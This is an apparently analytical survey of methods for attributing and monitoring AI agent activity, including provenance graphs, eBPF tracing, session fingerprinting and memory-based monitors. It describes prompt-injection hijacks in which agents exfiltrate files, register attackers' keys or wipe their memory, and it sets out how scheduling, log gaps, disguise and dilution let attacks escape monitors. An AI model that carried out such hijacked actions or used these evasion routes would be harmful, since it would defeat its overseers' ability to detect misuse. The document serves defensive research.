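In one of their examples, a computer downloads something from a blacklisted site and later sends more traffic to advertising servers. A web crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, could do both. Malware could too, but only if it had also contacted its controller without leaving a record. Suppose each harmless action carries a penalty of 1, each harmful action 4 and each unexplained observation 15 (the numbers are invented). The crawler explanation has a total penalty of 2, and the malware explanation, with its three harmful actions, has a total of 12.

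If the log also shows a burst of traffic on IRC, a chat system through which some malware receives commands, the malware explanation still has a penalty of 12, but the penalty for the crawler explanation rises to 17 because crawlers don't use IRC. As Sohrabi and colleagues point out, a person might have been chatting while the crawler ran. If the model allows for a second activity on the machine, crawling plus chatting explains everything with a penalty of 3. The choice between malware and an innocent explanation therefore depends on whether the model's builder expected mixed activity.

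The researchers tested the planner on a hand-built malware model with 18 states, using ten problems of each size. It found the true history in every problem with five or ten observations, and in five to seven out of ten with 40 to 120 observations. With randomly generated models of 50 or 100 states, it found no true histories with 20 or more observations. The test was also lenient, because the true history only had to appear somewhere among the planner's hypotheses, and the histories came from the same model that the planner used to explain them, apart from some added errors. An agent session with thousands of calls would be much harder to reconstruct.

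### Timing as evidence

When the log contains little besides timestamps, an analyst can use a self-exciting point process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones. An agent that receives a folder listing, for instance, will probably make another call soon. The rate of events at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ g(t − tᵢ),

where μ is the background rate at which new activity starts, the sum covers all earlier events, and g is the kernel, the extra rate that an event causes after a given delay. Because the rate is a sum, each term's share of it is the probability that this term produced the new event.

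Take time in minutes, a background rate of 0.1 and the kernel g(s) = 0.5·exp(−s). An event occurs at minute 10 after events at minutes 9 and 7. The terms are

- event at minute 9: 0.5·exp(−1) = 0.184
- event at minute 7: 0.5·exp(−3) = 0.025
- background: 0.100.

They add up to 0.309, so there is about a 60 percent chance that the new event follows from the event at minute 9, an 8 percent chance that it follows from the event at minute 7, and a 32 percent chance that it began a new activity.

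These are probabilities of direct descent. The event at minute 9 may have followed from the one at minute 7, with probability 0.068 / (0.068 + 0.100), or 40 percent. The chance that the events at minutes 7 and 10 belong to the same activity is therefore 0.08 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.32, four times the probability of direct descent. An investigator needs this larger number to group events as well as find their immediate causes.

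If the event at minute 9 were missing from the log, the same formula would give the event at minute 7 a share of 20 percent and the background 80 percent. So a gap in the log can make connected events look independent.

The model can also account for event types, with a separate kernel for each pair of types. Suppose the event at minute 7 was a read of a password file, the one at minute 9 was a software test, and the one at minute 10 was a send. If a read initially raises the rate of sends by 0.9 and a test raises it by only 0.05, the shares become 27 percent for the read, 11 percent for the test and 61 percent for the background, so the read is now a more likely cause than the test, even though it is older. Analysts can estimate the kernels from past logs with a procedure like Baum-Welch training, using these shares as fractional counts.

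This method has trouble with both very long and very short gaps between agents' calls. If an agent schedules a task to run an hour later, the kernel would give almost no weight to the link between that task and the call that created it. If two sub-agents make calls a fifth of a second apart, the kernel gives both calls almost equal weight as sources of whatever follows. Timing is then useful only when combined with evidence about content.

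### Following data and processes

In a provenance graph, the nodes are processes (running programs), files, network connections and users, and the edges are causal relations between them. An investigator can follow the graph backward from a suspicious event to its root cause, or forward to its effects (*Rising From the Ashes*, 2026).

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, build such a graph for agents by marking whatever an agent's activity reaches. Their rules are:

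1. A new process inherits the mark of the process that started it.
2. A marked process that writes to a file marks the file.
3. A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
4. When a marked child process ends, its parent becomes marked.

A program that reads the agent's file a day later still joins the graph, so delay matters much less than it does with a point process.

These rules spread marks too easily, a problem known as dependency explosion. If an agent adds one harmless line to a shared file, 50 programs read it, and each then writes ten files, the rules mark all 500 files, even if none contains anything from the agent. Some of this overreach is deliberate. Cui and colleagues' fourth rule keeps short-lived helper programs connected to the agent, whether or not any data passed back to the parent.

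HOLMES and KAIROS, two systems for detecting ordinary network intrusions, reduce the graph in different ways. HOLMES searches for patterns that match known attack techniques and connects the matches into the stages of a kill chain, so it can miss a technique for which nobody has written a pattern. KAIROS trains a neural network on normal activity and searches for connections that the network predicts badly, which means it can flag harmless work merely because it is new.

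A graph can also show how data moves between tool calls. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) links each argument of a call to the earlier call that supplied its value, or to the user's prompt. If it can't find the source, it labels the value unknown and treats it as hostile. In the five-call example, an edge from the read of deploy.yaml to the outside message would be strong evidence of theft, regardless of which agent the investigator had assigned those calls to.

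Language models make such dependency edges hard to draw, because a summary of several documents doesn't reliably show which document each sentence came from. The host could record that the summary depends on everything the model had read, but after forty tool results, every later call would be recorded as depending on all forty. Recording only the latest source would miss dependencies on earlier ones. In *Causality Laundering* (2026), a checker that followed the whole graph found an untrusted origin that an intermediate formatting step had hidden from a checker without a graph.

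### Joining an agent's trace to operating-system events

An agent's trace may show only that it ran a script, while the operating system can record which files the script opened and which computers it contacted. Joining the two records also requires working out which process caused each system event, because many other programs are running on the same machine.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs in the Linux kernel. It captures the agent's exchanges with its model in readable form, before encryption or after decryption, and records system events from the agent and the processes it starts. It connects a model response to later events using three clues: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether file names, addresses or commands in the response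 reappear in the event. A second language model then checks the joined trace for signs of trouble.

In one case study, planted text led a programming agent to send out a system file when it was supposed to build a project. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the actions as not fitting the stated task. The paper has three case studies but does not measure how often the links between responses and events are correct.

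Relying on process ancestry and timing can miss actions that an agent schedules for later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hijacked agent that schedules a task to run in an hour. The system's scheduler, which does not descend from the agent, starts the task long after the time window has closed. AgentLoupe instead labels each exchange with the model and attaches the label to the processes, files and network connections the exchange affects. In one test, the label on a script linked the scheduled task to the original request. In another, a later session followed a harmful instruction that an earlier session had left in a file, and the file's label connected the two sessions.

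To limit dependency explosion, AgentLoupe starts a new label for each independent prompt and keeps only a reference to the old one. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how many links are false or missing. They infer from AgentSight's design that it would fail in these two cases, but leave a direct comparison to future work.

*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) is more cautious. Its program connects a command in the agent's trace to a process only if exactly one recorded process fits, by default within three seconds. If several fit, it makes no connection. This avoids some guesses, but a unique match can still be wrong. If the true process is missing from the record and a similar one is present, the program connects the command to the similar one.

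A monitor that takes periodic snapshots is especially likely to miss short-lived processes. In Wong and Chen's tests, a process that lasted about 16 milliseconds appeared in 18 of 30 trials when the monitor checked every 20 milliseconds, and in none of 30 when it checked every 500 milliseconds. A simpler rule that compared only program paths did as well as their full matching method on the controlled tests, so those tests don't justify the extra complexity.

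The measured slowdowns vary widely:

| System | Increase in running time | Test |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | 0.4–4.9% | Three programming tasks, by Zheng and colleagues |
| AgentSight | 1.7–4.5% | Three programming tasks, by Bao and colleagues |
| AgentLoupe | 4.5–8.0% | The same tasks, by Bao and colleagues |
| Agent-Warden | 0.2–3.5% | Workloads on two types of processor, by Cui and colleagues |
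| ExecWeave | 62–409% | File operations and short-lived processes, by Wong and Chen |

ExecWeave's tests did not include time spent waiting for a language model. This waiting makes up much of an agent's running time, and including it would lower the overhead percentage, so the figures cannot be used to rank the systems. They also cover only the overhead of monitoring one machine. If an agent calls a tool on another company's server, local monitoring can record the connection but not what the server did.

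### Sub-agents, shared credentials and hijacked tasks

Wong and Chen note that a sub-agent may share a process with its parent. The operating system then shows one process for the work of several agents, so the process alone can't identify which agent acted. A host can prevent this confusion by recording which sub-agent made each call and which step launched that sub-agent.

If an agent issues five calls in parallel, their order in the log may reflect only which server answered first. A hidden Markov model would use that order to infer the attack's stage. An analyst can avoid this error by treating the calls as one unordered group, or by building a separate sequence for each sub-agent.

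Shared credentials cause the most trouble for the tool server, which may have little else to tell its callers apart by. If ten agents use one key, their calls form a single stream in the server's log. If each agent has its own key, an investigator can attribute calls by looking up the key, which takes less work and is more reliable than any of the statistical methods. Separate keys don't help if an intruder steals one, because the intruder's calls are then logged under the legitimate agent's name.

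Separate keys also don't help when planted text hijacks an agent in the middle of a task, because the agent alternates between the user's work and the attacker's in one session with one key. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to download some software and upload it to a code repository. A planted instruction also makes the agent register the attacker's access key and, three malicious calls later, clear its own memory. The call that clears the memory takes no arguments, so a data-flow graph can't connect it to the registration.

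AgentTracer connects such calls through the reasoning the agent wrote before making them. It also uses a language model to turn the user's request into a list of permitted actions, targets and conditions. An investigator supplies one call already known to be suspicious, and the program traces the unauthorised calls back to the outside material that started them.

Yao and colleagues tested the method on 600 successful attacks from two benchmarks, mixed in with 9,000 harmless background calls. It detected about 97 percent of the attacks and found the exact log line where the planted text entered in about 94 percent. On average, it recovered 90 percent of an attack's malicious calls, and 94 percent of the calls it attributed to an attack were part of that attack. It made errors when the language model misread the agent's reasoning, or when the reasoning used different names for the same object.

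The background calls make this test look harder than it is, because AgentTracer never analyzes most of the 9,000 calls. It finds the log entries that match the suspicious call, then examines only the calls made between the preceding user request and that call. The method needs the agent's written reasoning, which many logs omit. If the planted text was in a file written by an earlier session, AgentTracer would trace it to the file but not to that session.

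## Linking sessions to one campaign

When an operator spreads a campaign over several accounts, each session's log may hold one small part of it, with no identifier that links the parts. The investigator has to compare whole sessions and judge which ones belong together, because separating the activities within a single log doesn't show which other sessions are related.

Some defences work only if sessions have already been linked. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a monitor that keeps each user's 30 most suspicious prompts and reviews them together, so that harmless prompts can't displace them. The monitor works only if the provider can trace all the prompts to one user.

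A shared identifier is the best evidence that two sessions are linked. Suppose one pair of sessions in a thousand belongs to the same campaign, and two sessions used the same payment card. If half of linked pairs share a card but only one unrelated pair in a million does, a shared card is 500,000 times as probable when the sessions are linked, and the odds of a link go from 999 to 1 against to about 500 to 1 in favour. Suppose instead that the sessions only use similar tools in a similar order, which happens in 90 percent of linked pairs and 10 percent of unrelated ones. This similarity is only nine times as probable when the sessions are linked, so the probability of a link is still below 1 percent. Without identifiers, an investigator has only this weaker type of evidence.

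### A fingerprint for each session

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, combine several weak signals in a method called Asynchronous Attribution Fingerprint Vectors (A²FV). The method links sessions but does not identify the actor, despite the word "attribution" in its name. They consider an organisation whose teams run separate agents behind one shared proxy, and an outsider who attacks several of these agents at different times. The agents share no memory or messages, but the proxy has access to every prompt and, for each tool call, the tool's name, whether the call succeeded, the size of the data and the time.

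A²FV turns each session into three lists of numbers:

- **Structure:** counts of single tool calls and of runs of two or three calls, with successes and failures kept apart. It also counts which tool the agent tries after a failure and how often the calls match broad attack tactics.
- **Timing:** the number of calls, the session's length, and statistics on data sizes and the gaps between calls.
- **Writing style:** the frequency of short strings of three to five characters in the prompt, which reflect punctuation, word endings and favourite phrases.

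It compares two lists x and y by their cosine similarity,

cos(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (√Σxᵢ² · √Σyᵢ²),

which is 1 when the lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. For example, suppose one session contains list, read, send and another contains list, read, read, send. Counting single calls and adjacent pairs, the first session has five features that each occur once. The second has the same five, but with two reads, plus one read-read pair. Their similarity is 6 / (√5 · √9) ≈ 0.89.

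The final score is a weighted sum of the three similarities. To choose the weights, the researchers tried combinations in steps of 0.1 and kept the one whose clusters best matched the known campaigns in their calibration data. The chosen weights were 0.6 for structure, 0 for timing and 0.4 for style. If the two sessions above have a style similarity of 0.2, their score is 0.6 × 0.89 + 0.4 × 0.2 ≈ 0.61, whatever their timing.

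A clustering program then groups similar sessions and can leave isolated ones ungrouped. Once the weights are fixed, neither scoring nor clustering requires labels showing which sessions are attacks. But the score measures only resemblance, so sessions from two engineers with similar habits may score as highly as two sessions from one attacker.

### Results on synthetic campaigns

Park and colleagues found no public dataset that suited the task, so they built SCD-v1. Its main version has 2,000 sessions: 1,400 harmless ones, 300 isolated attacks and 300 sessions from multi-session campaigns. Language models generated the attacks from 36 invented attacker profiles, 24 of which were used for campaigns. Each profile specified a writing style, preferred tools, a timing pattern and a type of harmful task (the payload).

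The main measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a method scores a random pair of sessions from the same campaign higher than a random pair from different campaigns. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| A²FV | 0.82 |
| Tool structure alone | 0.78 |
| Writing style alone | 0.71 |
| Timing alone | 0.56 |
| All three with equal weights | 0.73 |
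| Structure and style with equal weights | 0.83 |
| Adapted single-session detectors | 0.51–0.52 |
| Language-model judges | 0.50–0.51 |

An equal mix of structure and style does slightly better than the calibrated weights, so calibration adds little. Most of the gain comes from leaving out timing.

The comparison with detectors and judges is less impressive than it looks. A single-session detector gives each session one danger score, and the adaptation treated two sessions as linked if their scores were close. Two unrelated attacks that both score 0.95 would therefore count as a perfect match. The language-model judges read the sessions in 40 batches of 50 and could group only sessions in the same batch. If the batches were random, about 2.5 percent of true pairs would fall in the same batch, and even a perfect judge would have an AUC of only about 0.51. The result shows that small batches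 are unsuitable for this task, but it is almost no evidence of how well a language model recognises a campaign when it can read all the sessions at once.

The figure of 0.82 also leaves out the harmless traffic, because both types of pair come from the 300 campaign sessions. Park and colleagues report a harder test in which A²FV ranked all 1,999,000 pairs of sessions, of which 1,728 were true. Two of the top 20 pairs were true, which is over 100 times better than chance, but an analyst checking those 20 would still have found 18 false links. The top 100 contained five true pairs.

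### Attacker, style or topic

A high score may mean that the method recognised an attacker, or that it recognised a writing style or a topic. This problem is well known in authorship research. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (2022) tests whether a program can tell which of two texts has the same author as a third. In the stricter version, the wrong choice comes from the same conversation as the third text, so the program can't find the right one by matching topics.

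Park and colleagues ran similar controls. They also ran A²FV on traces from OpenClaw and LangGraph, two programs for running agents, instead of the benchmark's simulated traces.

| Test | A²FV | Structure alone | Style alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCD-v1, all campaign pairs | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Pairs with the same payload type | 0.60 | not given | not given |
| Style crossed with attacker | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
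| OpenClaw, 48 runs | 0.70 | not given | 0.71–0.72 |
| LangGraph, 120 runs | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| LangGraph with four roles, 480 runs | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.84 |

When all the pairs involve the same type of payload, A²FV can't tell campaigns apart by topic, such as stealing keys versus collecting inventories. Its AUC then drops to 0.60, losing about 70 percent of its margin above chance. Park and colleagues correctly conclude that topic alone doesn't explain the original result, but topic seems to explain much of it.

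To separate the effect of writing style from that of the attacker, they generated 120 new sessions in which each attacker wrote in two styles and several attackers shared each style. The hardest test was to distinguish one attacker using two styles from two attackers using the same style. Style alone scored 0.27, worse than guessing, because it links people who write alike. Structure alone scored 0.69, and a repeat with a different language model gave the same figure. The full score was only 0.60 because style makes up 40 percent of its weight.

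This is the best evidence that something other than style links the sessions, but that link may not be the attacker. SCD-v1 gives every attacker profile preferred tools, so a method that recognises tool choices will recover the profiles. Real operators may not have consistent tool preferences. The GTG-1002 framework gave its sub-agents different jobs, and a session that scans a network has little structure in common with one that sorts stolen records.

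Structure does worse on the framework traces, where it is barely better than chance in both LangGraph tests. Most of the performance there comes from style, probably because the researchers deliberately wrote the requests in distinct voices. The result also depends on how the program describes a call. In the smaller LangGraph test, the AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.69 when the program used only tool names and left out the type of file each call touched. So A²FV can recognise an attacker by structure when the style changes in synthetic sessions, and by style when the framework changes in scripted ones, but no test shows that it can do so when both change.

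Searching for a shared purpose might avoid some of these problems. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes retrieving queries that serve the same hidden goal even when their wording differs. It presents the method as a way to choose cases for review and has no evidence of how common such campaigns are.

### Shared software and coordinated users

Two sessions can also look alike because they run the same software. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolls and pauses of browser agents built on 14 language models. Their classifier identified the model with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of up to 96 percent when it was trained and tested on the same harness, the program that connects a model to its browser. It did little better than chance when tested on a different harness.

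Timing was the strongest signal in that study, yet A²FV gave it no weight. The two results are consistent if the gaps between calls reflect the model and its harness more than the person using them. An investigator who links sessions by timing may therefore be grouping different customers of the same product. Comparing suspicious sessions only with harmless ones that use the same model and harness would reduce this error.

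Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied campaigns that copy a model by sending it many questions from many accounts and training another model on the answers. He added simulated campaigns of 50 accounts to real chat traffic and looked for groups with unusually similar queries. On 17 weeks of data he had not used to design it, the monitor caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100 percent of weeks, with about 2 percent false alarms. In earlier tests, monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost none.

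But the monitor detected coordination whatever its purpose. When ordinary accounts ran a standard mathematics test together, they triggered the monitor in 79 to 80 percent of weeks, about as often as a real copying campaign did. Students with the same homework can look coordinated too. Khilar concludes that a campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most distinctive harmless group in the same week. The campaign accounts also made up 14 to 50 percent of the accounts he monitored. When they made up 2.5 percent or less, he found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable.

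### Gaps and disguises

A²FV still works fairly well when calls are missing. When Park and colleagues deleted 30 percent of the tool events in SCD-v1 at random, its AUC fell to 0.79, and deleting half lowered it to 0.76. Removing the prompts instead lowered it to 0.78. On the framework traces, however, removing the prompts lowered the AUC to only 0.56 for LangGraph and 0.58 for OpenClaw. An organisation that stores only metadata, as Elastic did, might therefore have almost nothing to link sessions with.

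Disguise had a small effect in the published tests. AUC was 0.82 without disguise and 0.81 when the attacker changed all three types of feature at once, although the resulting clusters matched the campaigns less well. In a smaller set of 800 sessions, an attacker who knew which features A²FV used lowered AUC from 0.85 to 0.83. The paper mentions an earlier internal test in which stronger disguises lowered AUC to 0.68. The researchers did not test an attacker who can see the detector's scores and adapt to them, so performance against such an attacker can't be inferred from these results.

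### Fifty million pairs

The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of sessions. For n sessions there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

| Sessions | Pairs | False links at a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | about 50 |
| 2,000 | 1,999,000 | about 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | about 500,000 |

Suppose the 10,000 sessions include ten campaigns of ten sessions each. Each campaign contains 45 pairs of sessions, so there are 450 true links. If the scores of true and false pairs follow normal curves of equal width, a method with an AUC of 0.82 would find about 15 percent of the true links at a false-link rate of 1 percent. The investigator would get about 68 true links mixed in with half a million false ones.

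Clustering can make this worse. At a 1 percent false-link rate, each session has about 100 false links, and a program that grouped all linked sessions together would soon put nearly all 10,000 into one "campaign". If false links fall at random, avoiding this requires an average of fewer than one per session, which means a rate below about 0.01 percent. Even then, there could be up to 5,000 false links.

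The simplest remedy is to compare fewer sessions. If a first detector flags 500 sessions as suspicious, there are about 125,000 pairs to compare and about 1,250 false links. However, the comparison can't recover any session that the detector missed. Park and colleagues recommend filtering sessions this way, and would use A²FV only to choose cases for human review.

Another remedy is to compare sessions only within a time window. Ten windows of 1,000 sessions contain about 5 million pairs, a tenth of the original number. But if an attacker runs only one session in each window, those sessions are never compared with each other. *ProvAgent* (2026) investigates intrusion alerts one day at a time, so it can combine unrelated campaigns that happen on the same day and break a long campaign into fragments.

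Starting from a confirmed case is often better. Comparing one known attack session with 9,999 others at a 1 percent false-link rate gives about 100 false links, few enough for people to check. Khilar found that if other evidence had already exposed 30 percent of a campaign's accounts, query patterns could recover 96 to 100 percent of the campaign's accounts. He assumed that the campaign's size was known and set the threshold using the test data, so an investigator should expect to recover a smaller share.

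A provider that wants to stop a campaign in progress can't wait for a confirmed case. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) compares each new request with a summary of each existing cluster of sessions instead of with every earlier session. With 200 clusters, 10,000 sessions would need at most 2 million comparisons. The monitor adds the request to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough. It calls a language model only if the request itself looks suspicious or the cluster contains several suspicious sessions.

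In simulated traffic, this monitor caught distributed attacks about 30 percent earlier than one that judged each session alone, with almost no added delay for 99 percent of requests. The simulations included only 10 or 100 times as much harmless traffic as attack traffic, and Brown and colleagues report that the advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew. The harmless traffic came from programming, web and similar tasks, so a provider with many professional security testers as customers would presumably see more harmless clusters that look like attacks.

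Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) show in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that a linking method can remain precise when matches are rare, if it usually declines to answer. They split Reddit users' comment histories in two and tried to match the halves. One version of their method shortlisted 15 candidates by similarity and had a language model choose among them. They estimate that even if only one history in 10,000 had a match, the method could find about 9 percent of matches at 90 percent precision. However, it could draw on hundreds of comments per person, while an agent session may contain a single prompt.

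### Sharing fingerprints between services

A campaign may also cross the boundary between two services that can't exchange prompts. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, designed a fingerprint that one service could send to another after it detects a suspicious prompt. The service creates it in four steps:

1. Remove names, account numbers and other personal details.
2. Convert the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
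3. Replace each positive number with 1 and every other number with 0.
4. Flip some of the bits at random.

The receiving service fingerprints its own logs in the same way and counts the bits that differ between two fingerprints. At the main privacy setting, each bit has a 12 percent chance of being flipped. Matching still works despite this noise because two fingerprints of the same prompt, each with its own random flips, differ in about 161 of 768 bits, while unrelated random fingerprints differ in about 384.

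On attacks that a language model had completely reworded, BinaryShield reached an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for SimHash, an older fingerprint based mainly on wording. In a collection of 100,000 prompts, BinaryShield ranked the correct match first 79.2 percent of the time. Ordinary embeddings, which lack its privacy protection, did so 85.3 percent of the time but took 38 times as long to search. Every search in this test had a correct match, so the results don't show how often a service would report a false match for an attack that never reached it.

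Gill and colleagues designed the system for separate services within one company. Two companies using it together would also have to agree on the embedding model and on what to do about a match. The experiments covered only prompts, although the design allows a service to add details such as the tools an agent used. A match would show that two services received similar text, which could come from one attacker or from two strangers who copied the same attack from a public website.

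The privacy protection is also uncertain, because the researchers did not test whether someone could reconstruct a prompt from its fingerprint. Their formal guarantee limits what each published bit reveals, but the worst-case limit over all 768 bits is too loose to guarantee much privacy. A recipient who suspects a user wrote a particular sentence could also fingerprint that sentence and look for a match.

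### The privacy of writing style

Fingerprints of writing style pose a more personal risk because they can connect accounts that someone has deliberately kept apart. For example, the method that links two attack sessions could also link a whistleblower's work account to the one they use to ask about legal protection.

Lermen and colleagues used language models to match pseudonymous profiles from ordinary text. Their best method matched up to 68 percent of profiles at 90 percent precision, while the best method without a language model matched almost none. The language-model method relied mainly on what people wrote about, such as their interests and work, so changing one's writing style would offer limited protection. They also estimate that an AI agent identified at least nine of 125 scientists from partly redacted interviews about their use of AI. Prompts to a work agent can contain the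 same kinds of detail.

A²FV hashes the strings of characters, which hides the text from a casual reader but preserves the habits that make a person recognisable. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and advise organisations to restrict access, to delete the fingerprints of harmless sessions before those of flagged ones, and not to compare customers' fingerprints without explicit rules. They also warn against escalating a case on style alone. Dropping style from the score would protect people better, but on the agent-framework traces it would remove most of the evidence that linked the sessions.

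## Language models as readers of long logs

Hidden Markov models and session fingerprints reduce a log to numbers and lose most of its meaning. A language model can read the text itself. It may recognise that one session reads a password file and another sends out a summary of that file, even if the two sessions share no tools or writing style. It is hard to decide how much of the log to show the model. One session may be too little to reveal a campaign, but with the full log the model may miss a few important entries among the harmless work.

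### Three ways to show a model a log

CSTM-Bench, a benchmark Azarafrooz released in April 2026, compares three designs. Each gives the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent's written policy and users' messages.

| Design | What the model receives | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session judge | The messages of one session | One verdict per session | The session's text, once judged |
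| Full-log reader | All messages from all sessions, in order of time | Everything, until it gives a single verdict | Nothing, if the log fits |
| Selected-memory reader | Up to 50 unusual messages, the most unusual first | The text of those messages | Ordinary messages and the order of events |

If the per-session judge flags any session, the whole log counts as flagged.

In the selected-memory design, a small program chooses the messages before the model reads anything. A language model first writes example sentences that comply with the agent's policy. The program turns them into embeddings and calculates their mean μ and covariance Σ. It then scores each new message x by its distance from these examples:

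s(x) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), with weight w(x) = max(0, s(x) − τ).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ makes deviations count for more in directions where the examples vary little. In one dimension, a message three standard deviations from the mean would score 4.5. With a threshold τ of 1.4, the program would add it to the memory with a weight of 3.1. It would discard a message one standard deviation from the mean, which would score only 0.5. When the memory is full, the program merges two similar entries and shows the model only the text of the one with the greater weight.

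### Results on CSTM-Bench

The benchmark has two splits, each with 54 synthetic scenarios: 26 attacks, 14 ordinary harmless cases and 14 difficult harmless cases. Each attack averages about four harmful messages, scattered among harmless sessions. The difficult cases resemble attacks in form, such as a long run of routine approvals that ends with one more request. Seven written policies define what counts as a violation. One lets a customer-support agent answer questions about orders but not share credentials. Every scenario therefore has a definite right answer, which is often not true of real investigations.

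The second split contains the same attacks, reworded to make them harder to see within any single session. Concrete details such as file names stay the same, so the sessions remain consistent with one another.

| Design | Attacks caught, first split | Attacks caught, harder split | False alarms, ordinary cases | False alarms, difficult cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session judge | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 (64%) |
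| Full-log reader | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Selected-memory reader | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 (21%) |

The judge's false alarms make its perfect score on the first split less impressive. It can err on every session, and one wrongly flagged session is enough to flag the whole scenario. If a judge had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging each harmless session, it would flag 64 percent of harmless scenarios with 20 sessions (1 − 0.95²⁰).

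The judge's drop from 26 to 14 is also unsurprising, because Azarafrooz tuned the rewording against it. The full-log reader's drop from 23 to 13 is more informative, because nobody tuned the rewording against that reader. Both use the same model, however, and the rewording might have had less effect on a model from another company.

The paper uses "precision" to mean one minus the false-positive rate. By the usual definition, the selected-memory reader's precision on the harder split is 19 out of 22, or 86 percent. It would be about 6 percent if attacks made up 1 percent of the scenarios instead of nearly half.

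### Why the full log can hide an attack

A model's context window is the most text it can process at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Sonnet 4.6 has a window of a million tokens, and the longest log in the benchmark filled 14.8 percent of it, so the full-log reader received every message. It still missed half of the attacks on the harder split.

Azarafrooz attributes this to dilution. The reader has to give one verdict on 20 to 40 sessions, most of which look like authorised work, and a few anomalies may not be enough to change its overall assessment. The per-session judge never sees the harmless majority, so one bad session is enough. The two designs also disagree about individual attacks on the harder split:

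| | Full-log reader caught it | Full-log reader missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge caught it | 8 | 6 |
| Judge missed it | 5 | 7 |

In the six attacks that only the judge caught, at least one session still looked like a violation by itself. The five that only the full-log reader caught include a chain of credential thefts and an attacker who moves between identities. No single session in these five looked bad enough to the judge, but details that recurred across sessions could reveal the connection. (One passage of the paper gives the number of attacks with no visibly bad session as 14, but the results imply 12.)

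Flagging a scenario whenever either design flags it would catch 19 attacks, as many as the selected-memory reader. But it would raise false alarms on at least nine of the 14 difficult harmless cases, compared with three for the selected-memory reader.

Dilution is a plausible explanation, but the benchmark doesn't isolate it. Doing so would require adding harmless sessions to the same attack and checking whether the full-log reader's recall falls. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, ran such a test on three other detectors and found that their scores changed little. They claim in their introduction that dilution harmed one of the three, a selected-memory reader, but their results don't support this. None of the three read the full log, so the full-log reader may still be vulnerable to dilution.

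### How far to trust the selected memory

The selected-memory reader did best overall, but differences other than its memory could explain its lead. It had its own prompt and received messages in a different order. Azarafrooz leaves open how much of the gain came from the prompt.

The 50-message limit can't explain the gain, because the longest attack scenario contains only 40 messages and the memory never filled up. At most, the results support filtering out ordinary messages. They aren't evidence that a small memory can hold the important information from a log of thousands of entries.

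The sample is also small. On the harder split, the selected-memory reader caught seven attacks that the full-log reader missed, and missed one that the full-log reader caught. If the two designs were equally good, a result at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. Azarafrooz, who did not optimise any of the prompts, advises treating the figures as directional.

He works for Intrinsec AI, a company with an open-source plugin that selects messages in much the same way. He also tested a commercial selector but left out its results. The scenarios are public, so others can repeat the comparison, but they would have to write their own code.

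### Other detectors with memory

The monitor that keeps each user's 30 most suspicious prompts comes from *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025). They simulated users with 10 to 400 prompts each and measured AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a harmful case above a harmless one. Llama-3-70B scored 0.71 when it judged prompts one at a time and 0.86 when it judged a user's selected prompts together. A smaller model, trained on examples of the attacks, improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit of keeping prompts may depend on how well the model can use them.

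They also tried keeping only a user's most recent prompts, which worked when about half of the prompts were harmful. When a larger share were harmless, the early evidence dropped out of the memory. Choosing which prompts to keep by how suspicious they were reduced this problem, but false alarms still rose sharply as the share of harmful prompts fell.

Isak and Dressman point out that a login page or code for sending email may look harmless until the other parts of a phishing attack exist, and by then a memory based on suspicion scores may have discarded it. Their detector, Magnet, instead gives each account a checklist of the components that experts say each type of attack requires. A language model reads the agent's output in each session and marks the components it contains. Magnet flags the account once a set fraction of an attack's components are marked. Repeated and harmless sessions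 add no new marks.

They compared three detectors on 336 scenarios:

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Per-session judge | 96% | 45% |
| Selected memory of 20 messages | 95% | 72% |
| Magnet | 95% | 75% |

Either kind of memory clearly helped, but the difference between 72 and 75 percent is about five attacks if half of the scenarios were attacks. Magnet was less affected when many duplicate messages could take up space in the memory. With the most duplicates, it caught 66 percent of attacks, while the selected memory caught 43 percent.

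The test covered only two types of attack, and experts had written checklists for both. A checklist can't detect a type of attack that nobody has listed. Much of the harmless material came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which are easier to tell from an attack than a security tester's work is.

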